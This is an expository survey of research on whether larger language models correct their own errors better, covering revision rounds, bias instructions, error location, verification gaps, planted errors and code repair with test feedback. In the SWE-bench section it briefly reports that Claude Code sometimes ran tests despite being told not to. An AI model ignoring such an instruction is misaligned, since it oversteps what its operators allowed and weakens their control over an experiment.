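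A larger model should not normally be so much worse at grade-school math than a smaller one in the same family. The prompt may not have suited the larger model, or the scoring program may have failed to read some of its answers. The researchers did not report how many right and wrong answers each Qwen model changed, so their results don't show whether either explanation is correct.

Yang and colleagues measured those changes for Qwen2.5 and found that the larger model had a lower correction rate on GSM8K. But they used different prompts, and the larger model's first attempts were better.

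Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, tested six models over five rounds of revision, including Qwen2.5 at 3 and 14 billion parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six answered questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question came in two forms, with and without answer options. The revision prompt was neutral and only told the model to review its previous responses and give a final answer.

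Models with 14 billion parameters or more clearly beat those with 1 to 3 billion on their first attempts at the pronoun questions, but the gap was much smaller on the misconception questions. Accuracy rarely rose after the first one or two rounds for small or large models.

Revision depended more on the form of the question. Models changed few answers on multiple-choice questions, so they kept their right answers but seldom corrected their wrong ones. They changed many more when the question gave no options. The early changes were often improvements, but in later rounds the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

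This is evidence against a strong effect of size, but only over a limited range of sizes. Rahmani and colleagues note that they did not test larger recent models. They also report results mainly as curves of each model's overall accuracy after each round. These curves can hide a higher correction rate if the model also changes more correct answers to wrong ones.

The strongest evidence that larger models self-correct better is that they are less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones. This breakage was lower in the larger model of every family that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K. The evidence that larger models fix more of their wrong answers is weaker, because the correction rate rose with size on BoolQ but not consistently on GSM8K.

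### Moral self-correction

Researchers also use "self-correction" for a model's ability to avoid biased or harmful answers when told to. A widely cited size threshold comes from a study of this ability, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight sizes of Anthropic model from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All were trained with the same feedback data through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, so the study is a cleaner comparison of sizes than most of those above.

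One test used by Ganguli and colleagues describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. Without further instructions, larger models relied more on stereotypes in such questions. When the prompt asked for an unbiased answer, the trend reversed, and the instruction helped larger models more. For the largest model, combining an instruction with a request to think about avoiding bias lowered the bias score by 84 percent. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to correct for bias when instructed emerges at 22 billion parameters.

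The model received the instruction before answering, so it had no earlier answer to correct. The experiment measures whether a model understands a request to avoid stereotypes and can follow it, the two abilities that Ganguli and colleagues credit for the results. It provides little evidence about whether the model could find a mistake in its own work. The largest model could also overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law course, it favored white students by 3 percentage points without the instruction, but favored Black students by 7 points when given the instruction and asked to think.

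*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) later found the same ability in a much smaller model, using similar prompts on seven models with between 355 million and 70 billion parameters. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave fairer answers when told to avoid stereotypes, while a 1-billion-parameter model did not benefit and sometimes did worse. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Microsoft's Phi-3, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the questions about stereotypes.

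Liu, Xue and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's safety training. They tested models from four families with different training, and none between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, so 3.8 billion isn't a fixed threshold either. But their results show that a model with fewer than 22 billion parameters can follow this kind of instruction. The same readiness to follow instructions can also make answers worse. When the prompt asked for biased answers, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models became less fair on every test.

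## Noticing an error and fixing it

To correct itself, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. Li measured these steps separately because a revision can fail at any of them. The steps respond differently to scale. Larger models are better at judging finished answers and usually better at locating mistakes, though still unreliable at locating them. Models can often repair a mistake once they know where it is. But they use these abilities much less on text they have written themselves, where training seems to matter more than size.

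### Locating the mistake

In 2023, the main obstacle appeared to be finding the mistake. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. They recorded the first mistake in each solution, if there was one, and asked five models to find it. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 percent correct. With their best prompts, PaLM 2 reached about 25 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 15. People without special expertise almost always agreed on where the mistake was.

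The researchers tested repair separately from error detection by using the true location of each mistake. PaLM 2 kept the steps before the mistake, rewrote the faulty step until it differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5 to 22 percent.

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but this is weak evidence that PaLM 2 could work out what had gone wrong. The faulty step was not in its prompt when it wrote a replacement, so the method amounts to resampling from a well-chosen point. The method also turned up to 11 percent of correct answers into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, on the task where it helped most, it would lower an accuracy of 99 percent to 92.8 percent. They tested repair only on PaLM 2, so the experiment doesn't show how repair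 changes with scale.

Training can matter more than size for finding mistakes. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the five tasks and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every task. The small model beat the large one on four tasks, or on three when the large model used its best prompt.

Locating mistakes has remained hard for newer models. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first wrong step in a math solution even when they could see a correct solution. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on records of agents using tools. Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 percent of cases, and smaller models had particular trouble with long, complex tasks. An early mistake can cause many later ones, which makes the original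 harder to identify. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.452 at naming the decisive mistake in failed agent runs, the best result in its group, although it saw at most 1,500 characters of each step. These scores come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much models have improved since 2023.

### The generation-verification gap

A model may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one without locating any mistake. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability by what a model gains from filtering its own answers with its own judgment. They call the gain the generation-verification gap. For a model *f* that writes answers and a model *g* that judges them, they define it as

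gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*_g)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *J* is the average score of a set of answers, which is accuracy when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. *û*_g is the rating that *g* gives an answer, and *w* turns the rating into a weight. *f*[*w*(*û*_g)] is *f*'s answers after reweighting, so that highly rated answers count for more. In most of the experiments, answers rated above a threshold get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. When a model rates its own answers, *f* and *g* are the same.

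Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 60 are right. It approves 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 approved answers, 50 are right, or 71.4 percent. The gap between that and the original 60 percent is 11.4 points.

An accurate model has little room for such a gain, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gap by the difference between the best possible score and the model's average score, then average the results over all questions. In the example, the relative gap is 11.4 divided by 40, or 28.6 percent.

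They tested seven model families (Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5) on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, with 128 answers per question. The models had only been pretrained. When the models reasoned about each answer before rating it from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. For Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K, it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15.0 percent at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend, measuring 2.1 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.5 at 72 billion.

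The relative gap can grow even if a model's judgment does not improve. For example, a judge that always approves 80 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones has a relative gap of 10.7 percent when 20 percent of the answers are right, and 32.4 percent when 80 percent are right. The first-attempt accuracy of the Qwen-1.5 models rose from 11 to 75 percent with size, so some of the trend may come from better answers rather than better judgment.

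Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem by keeping the answers the same and changing only the judge, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Judges with more pretraining compute produced larger gaps, which is good evidence that judgment itself improves with scale. When the team kept the same judge and changed the model writing the answers, the gap shrank as that model grew. Song and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect, though their answers also leave less room for improvement.

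The trend is less reliable in models with further training, the kind people use as agents. It disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. The chat versions of Llama-2 still showed it, but there were only three. The gap also measures selection among many attempts, so a model could have a large gap and still be unable to repair a single answer.

Song and colleagues found no gap on some tasks. On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy very little at any model size, and Qwen-2 72B gained less than half a point. The researchers suggest that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking adds little.

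*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that whether a model can recognize an answer it can't produce depends on how often it has seen the fact in training. Models from four families, trained on invented facts such as the cure for a made-up disease, learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, and closed faster in larger models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Trivia may show no gap because models know most of the facts either well or not at all. But in this study the models were given candidate answers to judge, and a model may find its own wrong guesses harder to reject. The models trained on invented facts also kept accepting old answers after training had replaced those facts.

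The results were different for Sudoku. Checking a completed grid is much easier in principle than solving one, but a model must still be able to do the check to benefit from it. On small four-by-four puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters gained from filtering. Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8 to 25.8 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing.

### The accuracy-correction paradox

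In Li's accuracy-correction paradox, the most accurate model corrects the smallest share of its errors. This seems to contradict the expectation that stronger models should correct more of their errors if larger models are better judges. The table gives the full results on the 500 GSM8K problems, including a third model, Claude 3 Haiku, and the number of errors each model detected.

| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected in one revision | Corrected over three rounds |
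|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 | 45 (26.8%) | 114 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 | 43 (29.1%) | 90 (60.8%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 | 5 (16.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |

Given the earlier confidence intervals, the difference after one revision could easily be due to chance. Also, only DeepSeek's results support the paradox, since Claude 3 Haiku was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and corrected a slightly larger share of its own errors.

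The difference after three rounds is too large to be chance, but the models were correcting errors on different sets of problems. DeepSeek failed only 30 problems, so it must have solved at least 138 of the 168 that GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-3.5 could raise its correction rate by fixing its errors on these easier problems, which DeepSeek's rate excludes because DeepSeek had already solved them. A fairer comparison would use only the problems that all three models failed, but Li does not report these.

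If Li's error depth hypothesis explains the paradox, each model should correct its calculation slips more often than its logic errors. Li reports the mix of errors for each model but not how often each kind was corrected. The mix for DeepSeek also seems to omit some errors, because no whole number out of 30 gives the reported 44 percent. Even with better data, the effect of error depth would be difficult to separate from the effect of selecting harder problems, because harder problems probably cause more logic errors.

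Three models are too few to establish a general rule. On the satisfiability problems discussed earlier, the stronger models generally corrected a larger share of their errors. Li's results could arise even if larger models are better at correction, because their remaining errors may be harder to correct.

The detection counts are also hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100 percent. The counts do show that a model can correct an error without detecting it. Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 errors but flagged only 15 when asked, so it corrected at least 28 errors that it had not flagged. It may simply have solved those problems again.

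Li also gave each model its own guess about where its mistake was. Corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku, but rose from 5 to 8 for DeepSeek. Giving PaLM 2 the true locations had helped, so giving a model a wrong location may be worse than giving it no location.

### Errors planted in a model's own text

A model may also fail to correct a mistake that it is able to fix. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In one example, the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model corrected it. When the same claim was in the model's own answer, the model ended its answer there. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

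1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

Models often fail to fix errors in their own text that they would fix in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that were not using long thinking. On GSM8K problems, they reached the right answer 88.1 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 18.3 percent when it was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in their own text raised their accuracy to 79.6 percent. Across all three sets of problems, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could fix many errors that they normally left alone.

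The next table compares models of different sizes within each family on 448 math problems, using errors that language models had made in earlier solutions. The first three result columns show the percentage of correct final answers. Qwen3 30B and 235B use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters at a time, respectively.

| Model | Error in user's text | Error in own text | Own text plus "Wait" | Blind spot (%) |
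|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 19.4 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 46.0 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6 | 14.1 | 44.2 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 43.8 | 75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5 | 25.4 | 69.6 | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 52.7 | 89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.9 | 19.4 | 68.3 | 75 |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6 | 34.8 | 70.5 | 56 |

In each family, the largest model was the best at fixing errors in the user's text. Models' ability to fix errors in their own text showed no consistent trend with size. The larger Llama did much better than the smaller one, but it is also a newer version. The two Qwen2.5 models were almost equal, and Qwen3 32B did much worse than Qwen3 14B. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 improved with size, from 19.0 to 58.0 percent, while all four Qwen3 models stayed below 10 percent.

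Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples rarely contain words like "Wait" that introduce a correction, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

The experiment's design may account for part of the blind spot's size. When the error is in the user's message, the model gets a new turn to answer, but when the model's own text already contains an answer, it may just stop. The tested models also hadn't made the errors themselves. Tsui separately took mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these mistakes, most of which may have been beyond their ability.

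Models may also fix an error without mentioning it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* counted only explicit rejections of a wrong claim. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected arithmetic errors planted in its own reasoning, but rejected 87 percent of them when they were presented as stored memory. However, the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so relabeling the claim as memory led to more explicit rejections but not necessarily better answers.

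*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks at final answers instead. In one version, each model started a solution, another model inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued. In a second version, all the models continued from the same flawed beginnings, written by another model. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the models solved.

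| Model | No planted error | Error in own beginning | Error in shared beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

All seven models solved 88 to 96 percent of the problems when no error was planted, but their ability to recover from a planted error varied widely. First-attempt accuracy on easy problems therefore may not show how well a model corrects errors. Larger models generally recovered better, but training also mattered. QwQ, which was trained to reason, beat two models more than twice its size when continuing its own text, but did much worse than both when continuing another model's text. Silver and colleagues did not compare models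 of different sizes from the same family, so they could not isolate the effect of size.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters a passage of thinking and asked whether it was helpful. Larger models generally judged better, and they almost always recognized passages about an unrelated question as unhelpful. Models of all sizes had trouble recognizing reasoning that addressed the right question but contained errors.

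The researchers then inserted the same passages into the models' own thinking. Performance fell sharply, and larger models recovered no better than smaller ones. When the passage was the first tenth of a solution to an unrelated question, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong reasoning, but even then the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

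These results may differ from those of Silver and colleagues because the models here had to abandon a whole line of thought instead of fixing one detail. The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short unrelated passage. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider but only checked its work on the wrong question.

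## Debugging code with test results

When a program fails a test, the model doesn't have to judge for itself whether the program is correct, a step that often goes wrong in intrinsic self-correction. Given test results, stronger models generally repair a larger share of their failures than weaker ones. Part of that advantage would also appear if the models just tried again without the test results. The rest depends on tests that check the right thing, and agents working on real software often have to write those tests themselves.

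### One round of repair

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The model writes a program that starts with a maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The harness runs the user's tests. The list 3, 8, 5 gives 8, which is right, but the list −3, −1 gives 0 instead of −1. The harness sends the model the original request, the program and a message that the expected result was −1 but the program returned 0. The model has to infer from this that no negative number can replace the starting value. It rewrites the program to start with the first number in the list, and both tests pass.

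The debugging loop ends as soon as the tests pass. If the same tests also determine the final score, the score can't fall, just as it can't when researchers use an answer key to decide when to stop. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that repair works. Comparing repair attempts with an equal number of fresh attempts (resampling) is more informative.

### The 2023 comparison with fresh attempts

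Olausson and colleagues made this comparison for Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection that includes interview and competition questions. For each problem, a model wrote some initial programs and then one or more repairs of each. Initial programs and repairs each counted as an attempt.

Repairing code outperformed making fresh attempts only some of the time, and usually by a small margin. On APPS, repair raised GPT-4's pass rate by up to 8 percent relative to fresh attempts. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only when it started from many programs. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10 percent, and GPT-3.5, which was already near the maximum score, gained up to 3 percent.

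The benefit of repair depended largely on how the researchers divided attempts between writing new programs and repairing existing ones. When GPT-4 wrote ten initial programs for each APPS problem and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Having more starting programs makes it more likely that one of them is nearly right.

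The main obstacle to repairing code was diagnosing the errors. Code Llama did better when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained its errors, and GPT-3.5 did better with explanations from GPT-4. On APPS, these explanations made repair more effective than fresh attempts for both Code Llama and GPT-3.5.

Even GPT-4 repaired code more successfully when people explained the errors than when it explained them itself. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 write repairs based on either their explanations or its own. With its own explanations, 33.3 percent of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6 percent with the programmers' explanations. On competition problems, the pass rate was 3.7 percent with GPT-4's explanations and 14.7 percent with the programmers'. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly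 inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80.

### Seven newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with seven models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had up to five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 257 problems from MBPP. For each repair, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message.

Every model's score rose on both benchmarks. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 17 of its 28 initial failures, while Llama 3.1 8B repaired 16 of 54. Their scores rose by similar amounts, 10.4 and 9.8 percentage points, because the smaller model had more failures to repair. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in percent, the gain in percentage points and the percentage of initial failures repaired, calculated from Arimbur's results.

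| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | Gain | Failures repaired | MBPP, first attempt | Gain | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 9.8 | 30 | 55.6 | 16.0 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 10.4 | 61 | 67.7 | 23.0 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 14.0 | 58 | 65.4 | 17.9 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 6.7 | 52 | 72.0 | 20.6 | 74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 4.9 | 40 | 70.8 | 17.5 | 60 |
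| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 9.8 | 73 | 63.8 | 30.0 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 17.1 | 64 | 66.5 | 25.7 | 77 |

Llama 3.3 70B repaired about twice as large a share of its failures as Llama 3.1 8B on both benchmarks. The difference is too large to be chance, and it appeared even though the problems the larger model failed were probably harder. However, Llama 3.3 is also newer, so better training may account for some of the difference.

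In other comparisons, the share of failures repaired did not consistently rise with model size. Qwen3 32B repaired only 40 percent of its failures on HumanEval, less than Scout and Maverick, which each use 17 billion parameters at a time. Qwen3 had just 20 failures there, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its share is wide, from about 22 to 61 percent. On MBPP, where it had 75 failures, it repaired a larger share than Scout but a smaller one than Maverick.

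Qwen3's low share may also reflect the prompt. In a separate test with two rounds of repair, Arimbur asked some models to reason through the error before fixing it. Qwen3 then repaired 12 of 17 failures, compared with 6 of 20 when asked only for a corrected program. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 11 of 31 to 20 of 26, while Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 16 to 19 of 56. The larger models seem to have been able to diagnose some errors but did so only when asked. Some of the differences are noise, because Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt accuracy varied from 81.1 to 84.1 percent between runs that used the same first prompt.

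Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but part of it came from the way Arimbur's software extracted programs from the model's replies. Gemini's reasoning sometimes got mixed up with its code, so some repairs may only have made an already correct program readable to the software.

A test with Qwen3 shows how large this effect can be. When Arimbur turned on the model's thinking, long reasoning text got into the code and first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval fell from 87.8 to 75.0 percent. The model appeared to debug better, as the gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points and the share of failures repaired rose from 40 to 56 percent, but its final score fell from 92.7 to 89.0 percent.

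### Which errors get repaired, and when

Most of the failed HumanEval programs ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The models repaired about 45 percent of these wrong answers, compared with about 66 percent of syntax errors and 77 percent of name errors, in which a program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist. The message for a name error identifies the missing name, so the model has little to diagnose. Stronger models made fewer errors, but wrong answers remained the most common kind. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63 percent of wrong answers.

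Most repairs came early. The seven models began with 229 failures on HumanEval between them, and the first round of repair fixed 34 percent of these. The second round fixed 14 percent of the remaining failures, the third 12 percent and the fourth 4 percent. The first two rounds produced 76 to 95 percent of each model's total gain.

One reason is that models fix the easier errors first. Arimbur's settings probably contributed too. He set randomness to zero and showed each model only its latest program, so a model that returned the program unchanged would get the same prompt again and probably give the same reply.

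These results may not carry over to harder work. Both benchmarks are easy for current models and so widely known that their problems may have been in the training data. The error messages also came from the tests used for scoring, so they revealed part of what those tests checked. Arimbur tried four of the models on 50 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, and none solved more than 16 percent after five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from zero to 16 percent, but it started at zero partly because of the input and output format the problems required.

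### How much the error message helps

Stronger models also do better when they try again from scratch. Arimbur compared repair with five fresh attempts for four models on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with fresh attempts (79.9 percent, versus 76.8 percent with repair). Llama 3.3 70B and Scout scored higher with repair (93.3 versus 90.9 percent, and 89.6 versus 86.0 percent). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7 percent with both methods.

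Fresh attempts closed about 39 percent of the gap between first-attempt accuracy and a perfect score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and about 47 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. Repair closed 30 percent for the smaller model and 61 percent for the larger. The larger model's advantage was much bigger with repair than with fresh attempts, which suggests that it made better use of the feedback. But feedback was not the only difference between the two methods, because the fresh attempts used randomness and the repairs did not. For the larger model, repair also solved only four more problems than fresh attempts did.

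In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated these effects more carefully in small models. He gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on each of 378 problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. All retries used the same amount of randomness. In one condition, the model saw only the original problem. In the others, it also saw its failed program, with either only a notice that it was wrong, the test output, or the test output and a request to reflect on the failure. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

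| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Bare notice | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output was never clearly better than the bare notice. The two smaller models were less likely to succeed when shown the failed program than when starting again. In what Verma calls anchoring, between 33 and 68 percent of the retries by models shown a failed program were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh attempts.

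The models copied their failed programs about as much at every size, but copying lowered the larger models' scores less. Verma found the same pattern in a second family, DeepSeek-Coder. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 20.1 percent of problems on the first attempt and lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed programs with the bare notice. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 70.9 percent on the first attempt, lost only 1.9 points. A stronger model's failed program is usually closer to being right, so keeping most of it does less harm.

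Repair can therefore become more competitive as models grow, even if they get no better at reading test output. Verma did not test whether this holds for models well above 7 billion parameters. Arimbur's results suggest that larger models do learn something from the message, but he didn't compare it with a bare failure notice.

Cost matters too, because repair prompts contain the old program and its errors, and agents may call the model many times. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared methods by how much each dollar reduces the chance of failure. Suppose one run of a method succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c* dollars. A budget of *C* dollars pays for *C*/*c* runs, which all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). With a large enough budget, the best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

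−ln(1 − *p*)/*c*.

For example, an agent that succeeds half the time at 50 cents a run scores about 1.4, while a single attempt that succeeds 20 percent of the time at 10 cents scores about 2.2. One dollar buys two agent runs, with a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds, or ten single attempts, with an 89 percent chance.

Dong and Shigida compared fresh attempts with an agent that could run and debug its code, using 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and a limit of two dollars per problem. The fresh attempts solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of calls to the model. Splitting the agent's budget among three independent runs did not close the gap. However, the official judge identified any correct programs among the fresh attempts, and few users have such a judge.

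*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that six of the nine agents in which a language model directs the work only refine their latest attempt and never sample independent ones.

### Repairing real software

In a real software project, the agent has to find the relevant code among many files, usually without seeing the tests used to evaluate its work. SWE-bench evaluates agents under these conditions, using bug reports and other issues from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code to resolve an issue, and the benchmark then runs hidden tests on the result. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

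Test results may not be essential to coding agents. In *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three agents solved about as many of 200 SWE-bench tasks when they couldn't run code. Forbidding tests lowered the share of tasks solved by only 1.25 percentage points, averaged over Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. OpenCode, an open-source agent running the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 10 percent on average either way.

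The researchers could not distinguish any of these differences from chance, but with only 100 tasks per comparison, they could easily have missed a gain of a few points. In the main experiment, Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the instruction. When the researchers blocked test commands, it solved 63 of 100 tasks instead of 67.

The two stronger agents had little need to repair their code because they finished 54 to 66 percent of tasks with a single edit. In 81 to 100 percent of their failed cases, the code had passed the checks the agent ran, so the agent had no sign of the error. The figure was 11 percent for OpenCode, the weaker agent. Its checks usually caught the problem, but it could not fix it. As models improve, the failures that checks catch may disappear first, leaving errors that agents can't correct without better tests.

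Agents often write new tests for the issue they are working on, but writing them more often isn't associated with solving more issues. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8 percent of the tasks and wrote test files in only 2.4 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4 percent and wrote test files in 97.6 percent.

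When the researchers then told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 tasks, as many as before, but 27 of these were tasks it had previously failed, and it failed 27 it had previously solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner not to write test files, the models solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, respectively, which could be due to chance. Most models' test files contained far more statements that print values than statements that check them, so the models were often using tests to see what a program does rather than to decide whether it is right.

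### When the model writes the tests

A model that misunderstands an issue can make the same mistake in its code and in its test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a list is empty. A model that overlooks this case may change how the code handles other lists and then test only those. The test passes, so the model stops without fixing the bug.

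Code fixes that pass model-generated tests often fail tests withheld from the agent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment in which agents checked their fixes against tests that models had generated. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's initial fixes that passed those tests, 50 of 229 (22 percent) failed the withheld tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 58 of 176 (33 percent).

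Tao and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having one agent write a test without seeing the proposed fix. The harness kept only tests that failed on the original code. A second agent could then revise its fix up to five times using the test's output, but could not change the test. In one task from the web framework Django, the first fix skipped a check when a list was empty. The test exposed this, and the agent corrected the condition in its next revision.

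The next table shows how the source of the test affected Qwen3.5 35B on SWE-bench Verified. A test counts as reliable if it fails on the original code and passes with the project's official fix. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks solved by the original model and by a version with extra training in repair.

| Source of the test | Reliable tests (%) | Original model | After repair training |
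|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Original Qwen3.5 35B | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B trained to write tests | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Repair using tests from the original Qwen model lowered the agent's score by 3.9 points from a starting score of 61.2 percent, so the agent must have broken at least 6 percent of its correct fixes. A correct fix can fail a bad test, and the agent may then change the fix to pass it. With more reliable tests, repair raised the same agent's score.

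Better models write better tests, but test quality doesn't depend on size alone. Training nearly tripled the share of reliable tests without changing the number of parameters. The combined system's score rose from 61.2 to 72.6 percent, but it also used more computation, and more than half of the gain came from better first attempts after repair training.

Tao and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol as the repair agent. With feedback from official tests, its score rose from 81.5 to 89.7 percent. The original Qwen model gained the same 8.2 points from this feedback, but that closed only 21 percent of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.6. This is good evidence that the stronger model was better at repair when both had reliable feedback, especially since the failures it had to repair were probably harder. The comparison can't show whether size or training was responsible.

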